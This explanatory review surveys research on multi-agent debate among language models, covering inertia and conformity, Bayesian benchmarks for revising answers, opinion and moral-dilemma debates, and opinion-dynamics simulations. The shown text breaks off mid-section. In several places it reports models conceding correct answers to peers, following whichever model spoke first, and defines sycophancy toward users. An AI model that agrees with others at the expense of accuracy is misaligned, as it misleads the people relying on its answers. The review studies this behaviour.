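# Why language models repeat their first answers in discussions with other models

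## How language models discuss, and what counts as changing an answer

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. An instance is one running copy of the program with its own conversation, and the other instances in the discussion are its peers. Researchers have tried multi-agent debate on arithmetic, school mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge, mostly in the hope that a group would make fewer mistakes than one model alone.

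Some models repeat their first answer whatever their peers write, and others give up a correct answer because a peer disagreed. These results are easier to understand if we know what a model reads before it answers again and what the experimenter counts as a change.

The word "debate" also has an older use in AI safety. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes the two uses. In debate for oversight, models argue before a judge, who uses their arguments to assess answers that the judge could not check unaided. In the procedure described here, the participants revise their own answers, and a judge is optional.

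### One turn of a debate

In a discussion among three copies of one model, each copy first receives only a multiple-choice question and writes an answer with its reasoning. Before the second round, ordinary software assembles a new prompt for each copy. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) includes the template used in its experiments. The first copy's prompt begins with a line introducing the recent opinions of other agents ("agent" is the usual word for an instance that takes part in a group), followed by the full replies of the second and third copies. Next comes the line "This was your most recent opinion", followed by the first copy's own previous reply. The prompt ends with a request to use these opinions "carefully as additional advice", the question again, and an instruction on how to format the final answer.

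The model writes a continuation of all this, and the software reads the new answer out of it. The other copies do the same in parallel, so no copy sees what another is writing in the same round. After the last round the software usually takes the majority answer as the group's answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

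g(i, t) ~ model i [ prompt( q, o(i, t), g(i, t−1) ) ]

Here q is the question, o(i, t) stands for the peers' replies from the previous round, and g(i, t−1) is the agent's own previous reply. The sign ~ means the software draws the new reply at random according to the model's probabilities.

Only the model and what is inside the brackets can influence the new answer, and the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change during a discussion. A copy that "changes its mind" in round two carries nothing over into a new conversation. In this research, a model's "belief" is therefore only the probability it gives to each answer, based on the text in front of it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in stated belief as the difference between the model's responses to a question with and without some added text. Qian likewise cautions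 that the results of the opinion debates are contextual responses, "not lasting beliefs".

Experimenters can sometimes read this probability directly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models reply with "My answer is:" followed by a letter. They took the model's scores for "a" and "b" at that point and rescaled them so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. They could not access these scores for o1-preview, an OpenAI model, so they had only its answers.

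Answers alone don't reliably show whether a model's probabilities have changed. Suppose a model gives 60% to one option and 40% to another, and the software samples its answers accordingly. Two draws will differ 48% of the time, even if nothing has happened in between. A model's confidence can also fall from 95% to 55% while its answer stays the same. It is therefore useful to call any difference between the answers in two rounds an "answer change", and to reserve "update" for a change in the answer, or in the confidence behind it, that a peer's message caused.

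Even the probability is an incomplete description. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of a coin. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both put the chance of heads at 50%. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, a head on the next toss raises the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to about 51%. Two models with the same answer and confidence may likewise respond very differently to the next argument.

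### The method of 2023

The procedure became popular after Du, Li and colleagues published *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They compared it to solving an exam problem in two ways and rechecking both if the results differ. Copies of one model often give different answers to the same question. If each copy read the others' reasoning, it might spot their errors or its own, and the group would settle on a better answer than any copy's first attempt.

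Du and colleagues' first results supported this. Working mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, they had three copies debate for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among three copies without discussion was right 69.0% of the time, and the group after debate was right 81.8% of the time. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with so few problems, the gap between voting and debating could be due to chance. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have achieved.

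They also found the copies "agreeable", which they thought might be due to training on human feedback. Prompts that encouraged a copy to keep its own solution produced longer debates and better final answers. Some groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer and appeared confident in it.

The 2023 format is still in use. The debate prompt in *UMAS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in groups of language models, is nearly word for word the one that Du and colleagues wrote for arithmetic. Researchers have become somewhat less optimistic about debate, however. Choi and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to the voting, and Wynn and colleagues found that debate can make answers worse. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups they tried, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, though the smallest drops are within sampling error.

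### Two opposite failures

Du and colleagues print several debates in full, including one about the problem 4 + 23×6 + 24 − 24×12. The first copy answers −244 without showing any working. Its peer multiplies before adding and gets −122, which is correct. In the next round, the first copy works through the calculation and changes its answer to −122. The peer, after reading −244, redoes the calculation and keeps its answer. Both copies responded well, although only one changed its answer.

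In the other debate, Courtney reported a concert audience of 48, which overstated the true number by 20%. The first copy sets up 1.2x = 48 and gets 40, the right answer. The second copy takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. The first copy then writes that the second copy's answer is incorrect, but a few lines later it computes 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 itself. By the third round, both copies answer 38.

A model can abandon a right answer after hearing a bad argument against it, or repeat a wrong answer after a peer has given a good argument against it. Inertia is the tendency to repeat an answer, and conformity is the tendency to adopt an answer because peers gave it. Sycophancy toward users, which means agreeing with a person to please them at the expense of accuracy, looks similar to conformity but may have other causes. Inertia and conformity are also useful, because inertia protects a correct answer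 from a bad argument and conformity can spread a correct answer to a copy that could not have found it.

Reducing one failure can therefore make the other worse. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gave panels of three copies of one model questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It then recalculated the results of 6,525 of the debates as if the panel's first majority answer had been final. This would have preserved 251 correct majorities that were lost during discussion, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections.

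One of their smaller runs shows how little a rate of change reveals. The panel consisted of three copies of the Chinese model GLM-4.6, and there were 200 questions:

| | Majority right after debate | Majority wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right before debate | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Majority wrong before debate | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, and only 11 of 200 majorities changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Of the other 189, 146 were right from the start, so the panel had no reason to change them. Only the 43 that stayed wrong could be cases of harmful inertia, and even those can't be confirmed from the table. All three copies may have made the same mistake, so that none offered a good argument, or the panel may have moved from one wrong option to another. In six of the 11 changes, the panel made the opposite error and gave up a right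 answer. A low rate of answer changes is therefore compatible with sound judgement, with inertia, and with a few bad concessions among many easy questions.

High revision rates are also hard to interpret, because they don't show whether models moved toward correct answers or away from them. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers during debate at similar rates, 0.705 and 0.726. But the direction of their revisions differed. The Llama panel lost 8.46% of its correct majorities, and the Sonnet panel lost 2.15%.

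Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also sorted individual answers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They examined 960 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o had repeated its answer when asked again alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. In 295 cases a right answer became wrong, in 349 a wrong answer became right, and in 316 one wrong answer replaced another. Measuring only whether the group converged would not distinguish these outcomes.

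This sorting doesn't work for questions of opinion, because they have no correct answer. Qian points out that consistency on such questions is not necessarily right, and that changing position is not necessarily an error.

### How far a peer's answer should move a model

Probability theory determines exactly what a rational listener would do in the simplest kind of disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for each of a set of cities. In their example, the options for Ban Pa Sak are a) 16.8 and b) 25.3, and the model answers b. They then tell the model in a second prompt that another model, which is right 70% of the time on such questions, answered a.

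Suppose the first model was 75% sure of b. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs the two possibilities as follows:

- If b is correct, the peer has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time: 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225.
- If a is correct, the peer is right, which happens 70% of the time: 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175.

The new confidence in b is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or about 56%. The model should keep its answer, but with less confidence. An experimenter who records only the letter will see no change and cannot tell this model from one that ignored the peer and stayed at 75%.

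The same arithmetic shows when the model should change its answer. If the peer had agreed, the model's confidence in b should have risen to 87.5%. If two peers had said a, each right 70% of the time and making mistakes independently, confidence in b should have dropped to about 36%, and the model should have switched. With two options, the model should switch in response to a single peer only when the peer's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its answer.

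*CONCAT* (2026), a method for assembling teams of models, uses the same calculation but replaces the peer's known accuracy with its estimated confidence. It adds a second threshold, above which the listener ends up more confident in its final answer than in its first. For a model that starts out 75% confident, that threshold is 90%. If the peer's reliability is between 75% and 90%, the model should change its answer but be less sure of the new one than it was of the old one.

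This benchmark has two limits. It assumes that the peer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, which may not hold in the latitude experiment, where the prompt describes the peer as trained on exactly the same dataset. (The peer did not exist; the experimenters chose its answers.) The benchmark also covers only answers given without reasoning. In the arithmetic debate above, checking the peer's working line by line settled the matter, however unreliable the peer might be in general. There is no agreed measure of the strength of a written argument, so Du, Wynn, Li and their colleagues all score debates against the answer key instead.

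Still, the calculation suggests that some stubbornness is reasonable. Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade one copy of a model to change its answer about a fact when many copies had independently given the same answer. A model with justified confidence in its answer should be hard to persuade.

### Changes out of how many

The same discussions can make a model look volatile or rigid, depending on which answers are counted. Hao and colleagues put 4,900 questions to five copies of GPT-4o, and the copies disagreed on only 1,048 of them. On the disputed questions with complete data, 50.6% of individual answers changed after the copies had read one another's reasoning, though not always because of it. Assuming that copies with no dissenting peer would have kept their answers, the same changes amount to about 11% of all 24,500 first answers.

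The rate of changed answers in the latitude experiment also depends on which trials are counted. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could see its own first answer, it changed that answer in 13.1% of trials. These trials were split equally among advice that agreed, advice that disagreed and no advice. Every change came from the trials with disagreement, where the rate was 39.2%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In the GLM-4.6 run, the panel lost six correct majorities during debate and repaired five wrong ones, so accuracy fell by half a point. Yet the panel was more likely to repair a wrong majority than to lose a correct one, since it repaired 10.4% of its wrong majorities and lost only 3.9% of its correct ones.

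Inertia should be measured over an even smaller set of cases, those in which at least one peer offered the correct answer. Hao and colleagues counted 1,811 cases in which a copy began with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again alone. In 891 of them, none of the four peers had the correct answer either.

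## Opinion and moral debates in which models keep their first answer

Questions of opinion have no answer key, so inertia can be seen only when a peer holds a different view. Such disagreements are rare in some debates and common in others. This largely explains why members of one set of committees kept more than nine in ten of their options, while one model in another experiment gave way in four out of five disputes.

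### Fifty survey questions in three tones

Qian ran debates on 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion survey questions. They included whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl and whether China's trade policy toward the United States is fair. The committees had two or three members. Some contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Others combined Terra with Luna and Sol, also from the GPT-5.6 family, or with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers.

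Each member first chose an option and explained it without seeing any peer's response. In the two-member committees, the members then took turns replying to each other, for four replies in all. The friendly instruction asked the member to look for common ground and concede readily. The hostile instruction told it to look for weaknesses in every position, "including your own", and to agree only if genuinely convinced. Neutral turns had no instruction on tone. With each reply, the member also labelled how far it agreed with the peer's message, named the option it now favoured and stated its position in full.

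Qian took five measurements from these debates:

- the agreement label that the member gave its own reply;
- a second agreement label from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the reply without seeing the first label or the tone;
- whether the member's option differed from the one at its previous turn;
- for Qwen and Inkling, the probabilities behind the option;
- whether the member's last option differed from its first.

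Tone had a large effect on how much agreement members reported, but members rarely changed the options they chose. Across the six kinds of committee, they reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and in 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones, and Gemini's reading of the texts largely matched these reports. In the two-member committees, members switched options on 4.1–5.2% of turns, and 92.2–96.6% of final options were the same as the initial ones. Terra changed most often when it debated Luna or Sol in pairs, and even then it ended on a new option only 12.4% of the time. Three-member debates were longer and exposed each member to two peers, but they didn't produce more change.

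In an earlier version of the paper, Qian tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as members of a discussion, would keep disagreeing once an instruction to be hostile was removed. Qian took 39 first-round replies in which a member had disagreed with a peer under the hostile instruction, and had the same model write each reply again, once with the instruction and once without it. Averaged over the 19 questions, the new replies agreed with the peer 11.8 percentage points more often without the instruction. There was no difference on 14 of the 19 questions, so the result is only weak evidence that some of the disagreement came from the instruction.

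### How many members disagreed to begin with

Qian does not report how many pairs started with different options, so the rate of unchanged answers is weak evidence of inertia. On the question about university education, for example, Terra and Inkling both began with "completely disagree". Under the hostile instruction, Terra objected that university is not the best path for everyone and that calling it a fundamental right goes too far. Inkling largely accepted both corrections. Both models kept their shared option, which neither had a reason to change.

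The closest available substitute is the label on the peer's preceding message. If the peer reported disagreement, the member had at least met some opposition. Adding up the sampled turns in Qian's results for two-member committees gives the following picture:

| | Copies of one model | One model family | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that followed a peer's disagreement | 12% | 20% | 27% |
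| Option switched on those turns | 22–25% | about 22% | about 12% |
| Option switched on all turns | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

On most turns, then, the member was answering a peer that already agreed with it, wholly or with reservations. When a peer objected, members switched at two to six times the overall rate. They still kept their option in at least three out of four cases, which may reflect inertia, weak objections, or both.

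In 55 of roughly 2,000 sampled turns, a peer objected and the member then reported strong agreement with the objection. Members switched answers in about 46 of those turns, which account for half of all switches in the sample. After agreeing strongly with an objection, members switched every time in the two kinds of committee made up of OpenAI models and 55% of the time in the mixed committees. When members kept disagreeing with an objection, they switched in at most 3.1% of cases.

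This pattern is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems. A model writes its agreement label and its chosen option in the same reply, and a model that strongly agrees with an argument for option A will usually also choose A. The label therefore identifies the concessions but doesn't explain why the models made them.

Qian prints one concession, drawn at random from the mixed committees, on whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms nobody and needs no moral approval. Inkling, which had chosen "morally acceptable", replied that people who answer such a survey ordinarily take the question to be about same-sex relationships and gay people's place in society, so Terra's option could look like an evasion. Terra agreed and switched. The two had held much the same moral view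 but had read the question differently. Terra's own reasoning had not included Inkling's point about the ordinary reading, and Qian suspects that such omissions are rare when every member works from the same prompt and similar knowledge.

In a further experiment, Qian made sure that members met opposition. At 300 points in the mixed two-member debates, Qian privately told one member to argue against the message it had just received. Of the members who received these challenges, 76.0% reported leaning toward disagreement with the challenger, compared with 25.7% when the same debates ran naturally. Only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates.

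That result rules out the simple explanation that members would readily change their answers if somebody opposed them. It does not establish that they were stubborn, because the challengers had been told to disagree, often with a conclusion they shared. A model that has rejected the idea that education matters more for boys should not accept it just because a peer was told to defend it.

### The probabilities behind unchanged options

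A model can become less sure of an option without switching, so Qian measured the probability that Qwen and Inkling gave to the option they already held. This probability rose on average from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling between one turn and the next. Even when a peer had objected and the model kept disagreeing, the probability fell by only 0.3 points for Qwen and 6.0 points for Inkling.

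These averages leave out each member's first turn. Before Qwen wrote its first answer, the option it went on to choose had a probability of 45.9%. Once that answer was in its context, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these increases simply to having stated an answer. They were much larger than any later effect of a peer's argument.

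Qian found more movement in another test, which showed each model its earlier written position and asked how much it now agreed with the whole text, on a scale from 1 to 7. Just before the question, the model saw either the peer's argument or a filler of the same length, a procedural sentence about a moderator and the time. When a peer objected and Qwen kept disagreeing, its expected rating was 5.81 after the argument and 6.74 after the filler. When a peer strongly agreed, the rating was almost the same after either text. Inkling's ratings barely changed in any condition.

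The peer's objections lowered Qwen's agreement with its earlier reasons by about one step, from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", but did not change its conclusion. This counts as an update under the definition used here, because the comparison with the filler isolates the effect of what the peer wrote. However, both models reasoned before writing their debate replies, while Qian measured the probabilities with reasoning switched off, so the measurements may not match what a model would conclude after thinking the objection through.

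### Who is to blame in a thousand everyday conflicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) report the number of initial disagreements between models in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 3,272 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters had disagreed most. A model could blame the post's author, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

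The debates used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three date from 2025 or from before reasoning models came into everyday use, and newer models may behave differently. In the parallel protocol, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. The debate ended if they agreed. Otherwise, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt's instructions were to make the correct verdict the first priority and not to switch merely for the sake of consensus.

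Sachdeva and van Nuenen report how often a model changed its first verdict as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas. A model could only change in a debate that went beyond the first round, so dividing by the share of initial disagreements shows how often it changed when a peer actually contradicted it:

| Pair | Disagreed in round 1 | Changed, of all dilemmas | Changed, of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
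| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT-4.1 9% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% | Gemini 89%, GPT-4.1 1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47–50% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | about 70% each |

(The published outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, hence the range in the last row.)

The conversion changes how flexible Claude and Gemini appear. Claude gave up its first verdict in more than four out of five disputes with GPT-4.1, although its revision rate of 28% suggests only moderate flexibility. The conversion makes little difference for GPT-4.1, which changed six verdicts in 464 disputes with Gemini.

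Models that changed their verdict did not always move toward their partner's. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is the clearest example. It changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more often than any other model, yet 28–31% of its debates ended without agreement, about twice the share for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. In a fifth of its unresolved debates, it had changed its verdict but still did not match its partner's.

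GPT-4.1's persistence also does not show that it was wrong to persist. It leaned strongly towards blaming the other party, doing so in 79–85% of cases in the first round, compared with 51–56% for Claude and Gemini. When Claude changed its verdict in disputes with GPT-4.1, it most often went from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party. As a result, the joint verdicts took on much of GPT-4.1's leaning. The dilemmas were chosen because people disagreed about them, so no one can say whether this made the verdicts better.

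The models' explanations also became more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured how far two lists overlapped. In disputes between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended in agreement, the overlap rose from 0.345 to 0.453, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. In unresolved disputes it rose from 0.286 to 0.304. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have copied a reason to support a verdict they had already written, since the required format put the verdict before the explanation.

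### Separating inertia from conformity

To compare the models across all the debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict a score. In simplified notation, the score of verdict v is

score(v) = model's general preference for v + dilemma's pull toward v + α × [the model chose v last round] + γ₁ × [votes for v in earlier rounds] + γ₂ × [votes for v earlier in this round]

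The bracket after α is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The model is more likely to choose a verdict with a higher score. The coefficient α measures inertia, and the two γ coefficients measure conformity. The last term is always zero in the parallel protocol, where no model sees a verdict from the current round.

Having chosen a verdict in the previous round multiplied a model's odds of choosing it again by 8.31 for GPT-4.1, 4.39 for Claude and 2.76 for Gemini. These factors are called odds ratios. If two verdicts were otherwise equally likely and the rest could be ignored, GPT-4.1 would have odds of 8.31 to 1 of repeating the one it chose last time, so it would repeat it 89% of the time. The figure would be 81% for Claude and 73% for Gemini.

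The ranking of the models stayed the same when Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted another version in which inertia and conformity can strengthen each other. This version described the data better and lowered the ratios to about 6.4, 2.4 and 1.9.

The meaning of the coefficient is less clear. The formula allows for a model's general preferences and for features of a dilemma that affect all models alike, but not for one model's own view of one dilemma. For example, if GPT-4.1 has a settled opinion about a particular quarrel over wedding invitations, it will give the same verdict each round even if its earlier text has no influence on it, and the formula will count that repetition as inertia.

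A set of verdicts given alone helps to judge how much this matters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen put all the dilemmas to each model three more times without any debate. The verdicts differed from those in the first round of debate on 13–15% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1, 22–29% for Claude and 46–47% for Gemini. So the model with the highest inertia was also the most consistent when it started afresh, which suggests that part of its inertia is simply a steadier opinion. (Gemini's figure partly reflects the change of prompt, since without the debate instructions it blamed both sides far more often.)

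A steady opinion cannot fully explain why GPT-4.1 kept its verdicts, though. If it had judged the dilemma afresh in each of its 464 disputes with Gemini and changed its verdict 13% of the time, it would have changed about 60 verdicts, but it changed only six. Disputed dilemmas are probably harder than average, which would make fresh verdicts vary even more. Either the debate instructions or the presence of its first verdict earlier in the conversation kept GPT-4.1 from changing its answer more often.

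### GPT-4.1 when another model speaks first

In the second protocol, the models spoke one after another, and each saw the verdicts already given in that round. GPT-4.1 had held out against Claude in 91% of their parallel disputes, but it mostly followed Claude when it spoke second. Nearly 90% of these debates ended in agreement in the first round, whereas the two models had agreed on 66.1% of dilemmas when they answered independently. Seeing Claude's verdict first therefore removed roughly seven in ten of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

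Reversing the order, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude second, had the opposite effect. Only about 40% of debates ended in the first round, well below the rate for independent answers. Claude seems to have disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after seeing its verdict than it would have by chance. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1 and agreed with whichever model preceded it about 90% of the time.

The odds ratios for following a verdict from the same round were 9.20 for GPT-4.1, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, where 1 means no influence. One peer's verdict from earlier in the round influenced GPT-4.1 about as much as its own verdict from the previous round (9.20 against 8.31). DeepSeek-V3.2 had high inertia and a ratio of about 0.5, so a peer's verdict made it less likely to give the same one.

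Counting answer changes would miss most of GPT-4.1's conformity here. When it speaks second and agrees at once, the debate ends without it having given a different verdict to change. In both protocols, GPT-4.1 tended to repeat a verdict that was already in the conversation when its turn came, which was its own in the parallel protocol and its peer's in the sequential one. This doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 also revised its own verdicts more often in the sequential debates, and in groups of three it did so most when it spoke directly after Claude.

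Speaking order also affected the outcome. In three-way debates where GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the blame on the other party. This skew disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Instructions affected how often the models changed their verdicts, but not which model changed most often. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a prompt that made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1 had the largest relative increase but remained the least flexible. Unresolved debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell from 17.4% to 7.3% with this prompt, and rose to 23.9% with a prompt to convince their opponent.

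### Where long conversations end

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied debates longer than four rounds. They had pairs of models debate for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. One model had to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and both received reasons for their side. Ko and Geiping then converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers, and subtracted the average for the topic. The result mostly reflects how a model writes and argues.

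When both participants were copies of one model, different models' conversations began close together, then moved apart toward regions typical of each model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states a physical system tends to settle into. The same separation appeared when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Their score for how well each region is separated from its nearest neighbour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula adds the spread of both regions to the distance between them and so always gives more than 1. They report that every model scores above 1, but two equally wide regions with the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

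Ko and Geiping then paired different models. They drew a line from where a model ends up when talking with its own copy to where its partner ends up when talking with its own copy, and measured how far along the line the model had moved. A value of 0 means the partner made no difference in that direction, and 1 means the model ended where the partner normally does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up some of its habits, especially its remarks about the conversation itself. But models also moved off the line, by 0.73 to 0.89 of its length, so the partner's usual manner explains only part of where a conversation ended.

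Models sometimes wrote more alike without moving closer in opinion. After every turn, each model rated its stance from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward the middle whichever side they had to defend, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive, even where its messages grew closer to its partner's. It had also leaned toward support in conversations without assigned sides, so its persistence may be due as much to its own leaning as to the side it was assigned.

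A model that gives up an opening position assigned by an experimenter may be returning to the answer it would have given unprompted. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of models. They gave each agent some of the facts about a case and a starting position of yes or no, then had groups of copies of the same model discuss the case for three rounds. The cases were 710 moral conflicts from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news articles, and the models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

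The positions within a group became more alike from round to round. Wan and colleagues then asked the same model each question directly, with no discussion and no assigned position. The group's final majority matched that direct answer in 59–76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of question and who could read whose messages. By chance alone, the two would match half the time if yes and no were equally common, and more often if one answer were more common in both. The model's own leaning therefore seems to have a real but moderate influence on the final majority, and other factors also do a good deal to decide it.

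The discussions also lost much of the information that could have justified a change of mind. Wan and colleagues marked the facts whose omission could alter the judgement on a case and checked which of them still appeared in any agent's message. After three rounds, 22–72% had disappeared. Some loss is natural when a model rewrites its position several times, but discussion increased it. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of these facts over three rounds without contact and 67.8% when all of them could read one another's messages. A prompt that made agents stubborn preserved the variety of positions but did little to reduce the loss of facts.

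This loss of facts led to wrong judgements. Wan and colleagues selected less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. When agents who each held only some of the facts discussed these cases, the group judged 19.2% of them wrongly. A peer's argument can correct a mistaken answer only if the relevant fact is still in the conversation when the models reconsider the answer.

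### Simulations in which opinions converge

Other studies use language models to simulate how opinions spread through a population, and report steady convergence. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), Cau and Pansanella simulated debates over many rounds and found that the populations consistently moved toward agreement. The agents were more likely to adopt an opinion that was more agreeable relative to how the discussion was framed, and fallacious arguments measurably influenced them. Cau and Pansanella conclude that the agents were selective and not merely eager to please.

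These results are hard to compare with Qian's, because an "opinion" in such a simulation can be a number that the software stores. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), one agent argues for its position and the other replies with ACCEPT, REJECT or IGNORE. The software then moves the replying agent's opinion one step toward the speaker's if it accepts, moves it one step away if it rejects, and leaves it unchanged if it ignores the argument. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), which used Llama and Mistral models, also treats acceptance as a move toward the other agent's opinion.

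Such a rule counts stated agreement as a change of opinion. In Qian's debates, a friendly instruction produced strong agreement in most replies, but the models kept their chosen options. Under the rule, a population of agents that often say "accept" will be recorded as converging, whether or not any agent would answer the original question differently.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), two agents are each given an opinion between −2 and +2 through a prepared chain of reasoning, and then discuss a topic such as climate change. This guarantees that they disagree at the start, whereas Qian's committees often did not. It also means that the experimenter chooses each agent's first answer. The study measures opinions with a separate question and then deletes that question from the conversation, so an agent's earlier rating cannot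 influence its next one.

The mathematics of opinion dynamics, a field that long predates language models, offers a way to tell influence from leaning. In the simplest formula, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions. A later version by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen adds an attachment to one's first opinion:

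next opinion = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × own first opinion

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how open a person is to influence. At s = 1 the formula is DeGroot's, and at s = 0 the person repeats their first answer forever. For any s, nobody's opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions, so if two people begin at 0.3 and 0.6, neither can reach 0.8.

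According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), some language models move outside the range of opinions their group started with. A pull toward an opinion that nobody in the group has expressed could explain this, since averaging opinions or keeping a first answer would leave a model within that range. The pull may come from the model's own leaning, which Wan and colleagues found in their final majorities.

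The classical formulas work reasonably well for other groups. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both to discussions on a neutral topic. In groups of different models, influence was unequal. Agents with extreme views responded selectively, while models with intermediate views, such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, mediated between the camps. How much a model changed its opinion depended on its initial stance, its trust in itself and its openness to others.

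Such fits are still rare. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that no earlier study had compared rival formulas across language models under the same protocol. So when one simulation converges and another does not, the cause may be the model, the opinion-update rule, or the positions the experimenter assigned.

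## What happens when a model can see its own earlier answer

In an ordinary debate, the prompt contains both the model's own previous answer and its peers' answers. Inertia and conformity both affect the new answer, so that answer alone doesn't show how strong each one was. Kumaran and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and University College London, separated the two by removing the model's earlier answer from half of the conversations. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

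### Two latitudes and an invented adviser

In the latitude experiment, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered again after a second prompt gave it an invented adviser's answer. Three features of that second prompt varied:

- It showed the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place.
- The adviser agreed with the model, disagreed with it, or gave no answer (again "xx").
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points.

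This gives 36 versions of the prompt. Gemma 3 12B, the model behind most of the results, answered 2,000 questions in each version.

When its first answer is hidden, the model answers using only the question and the advice. A "change" then means only that the new answer differs from the one the experimenters recorded. Some answers will differ by chance or because the second prompt is worded differently, and the trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure how often this happens.

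| Share of answers that changed | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Adviser agreed | near 0% | 0% |
| Adviser disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All trials | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

In trials without advice, which isolate the effect of inertia, Gemma changed about one answer in eight when its first answer was hidden and none in 12,000 trials when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched to the adviser's answer less than half as often if it could see its own first answer than if it could not. Even with its first answer visible, Gemma switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher.

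### Reading confidence from the next letter

These rates don't show whether Gemma switched too often or too rarely, which depends on how sure it was to begin with. Kumaran and colleagues measured that from the raw scores, called logits, that Gemma gave to "a" and "b" before the software picked one. They rescaled the two scores into a confidence:
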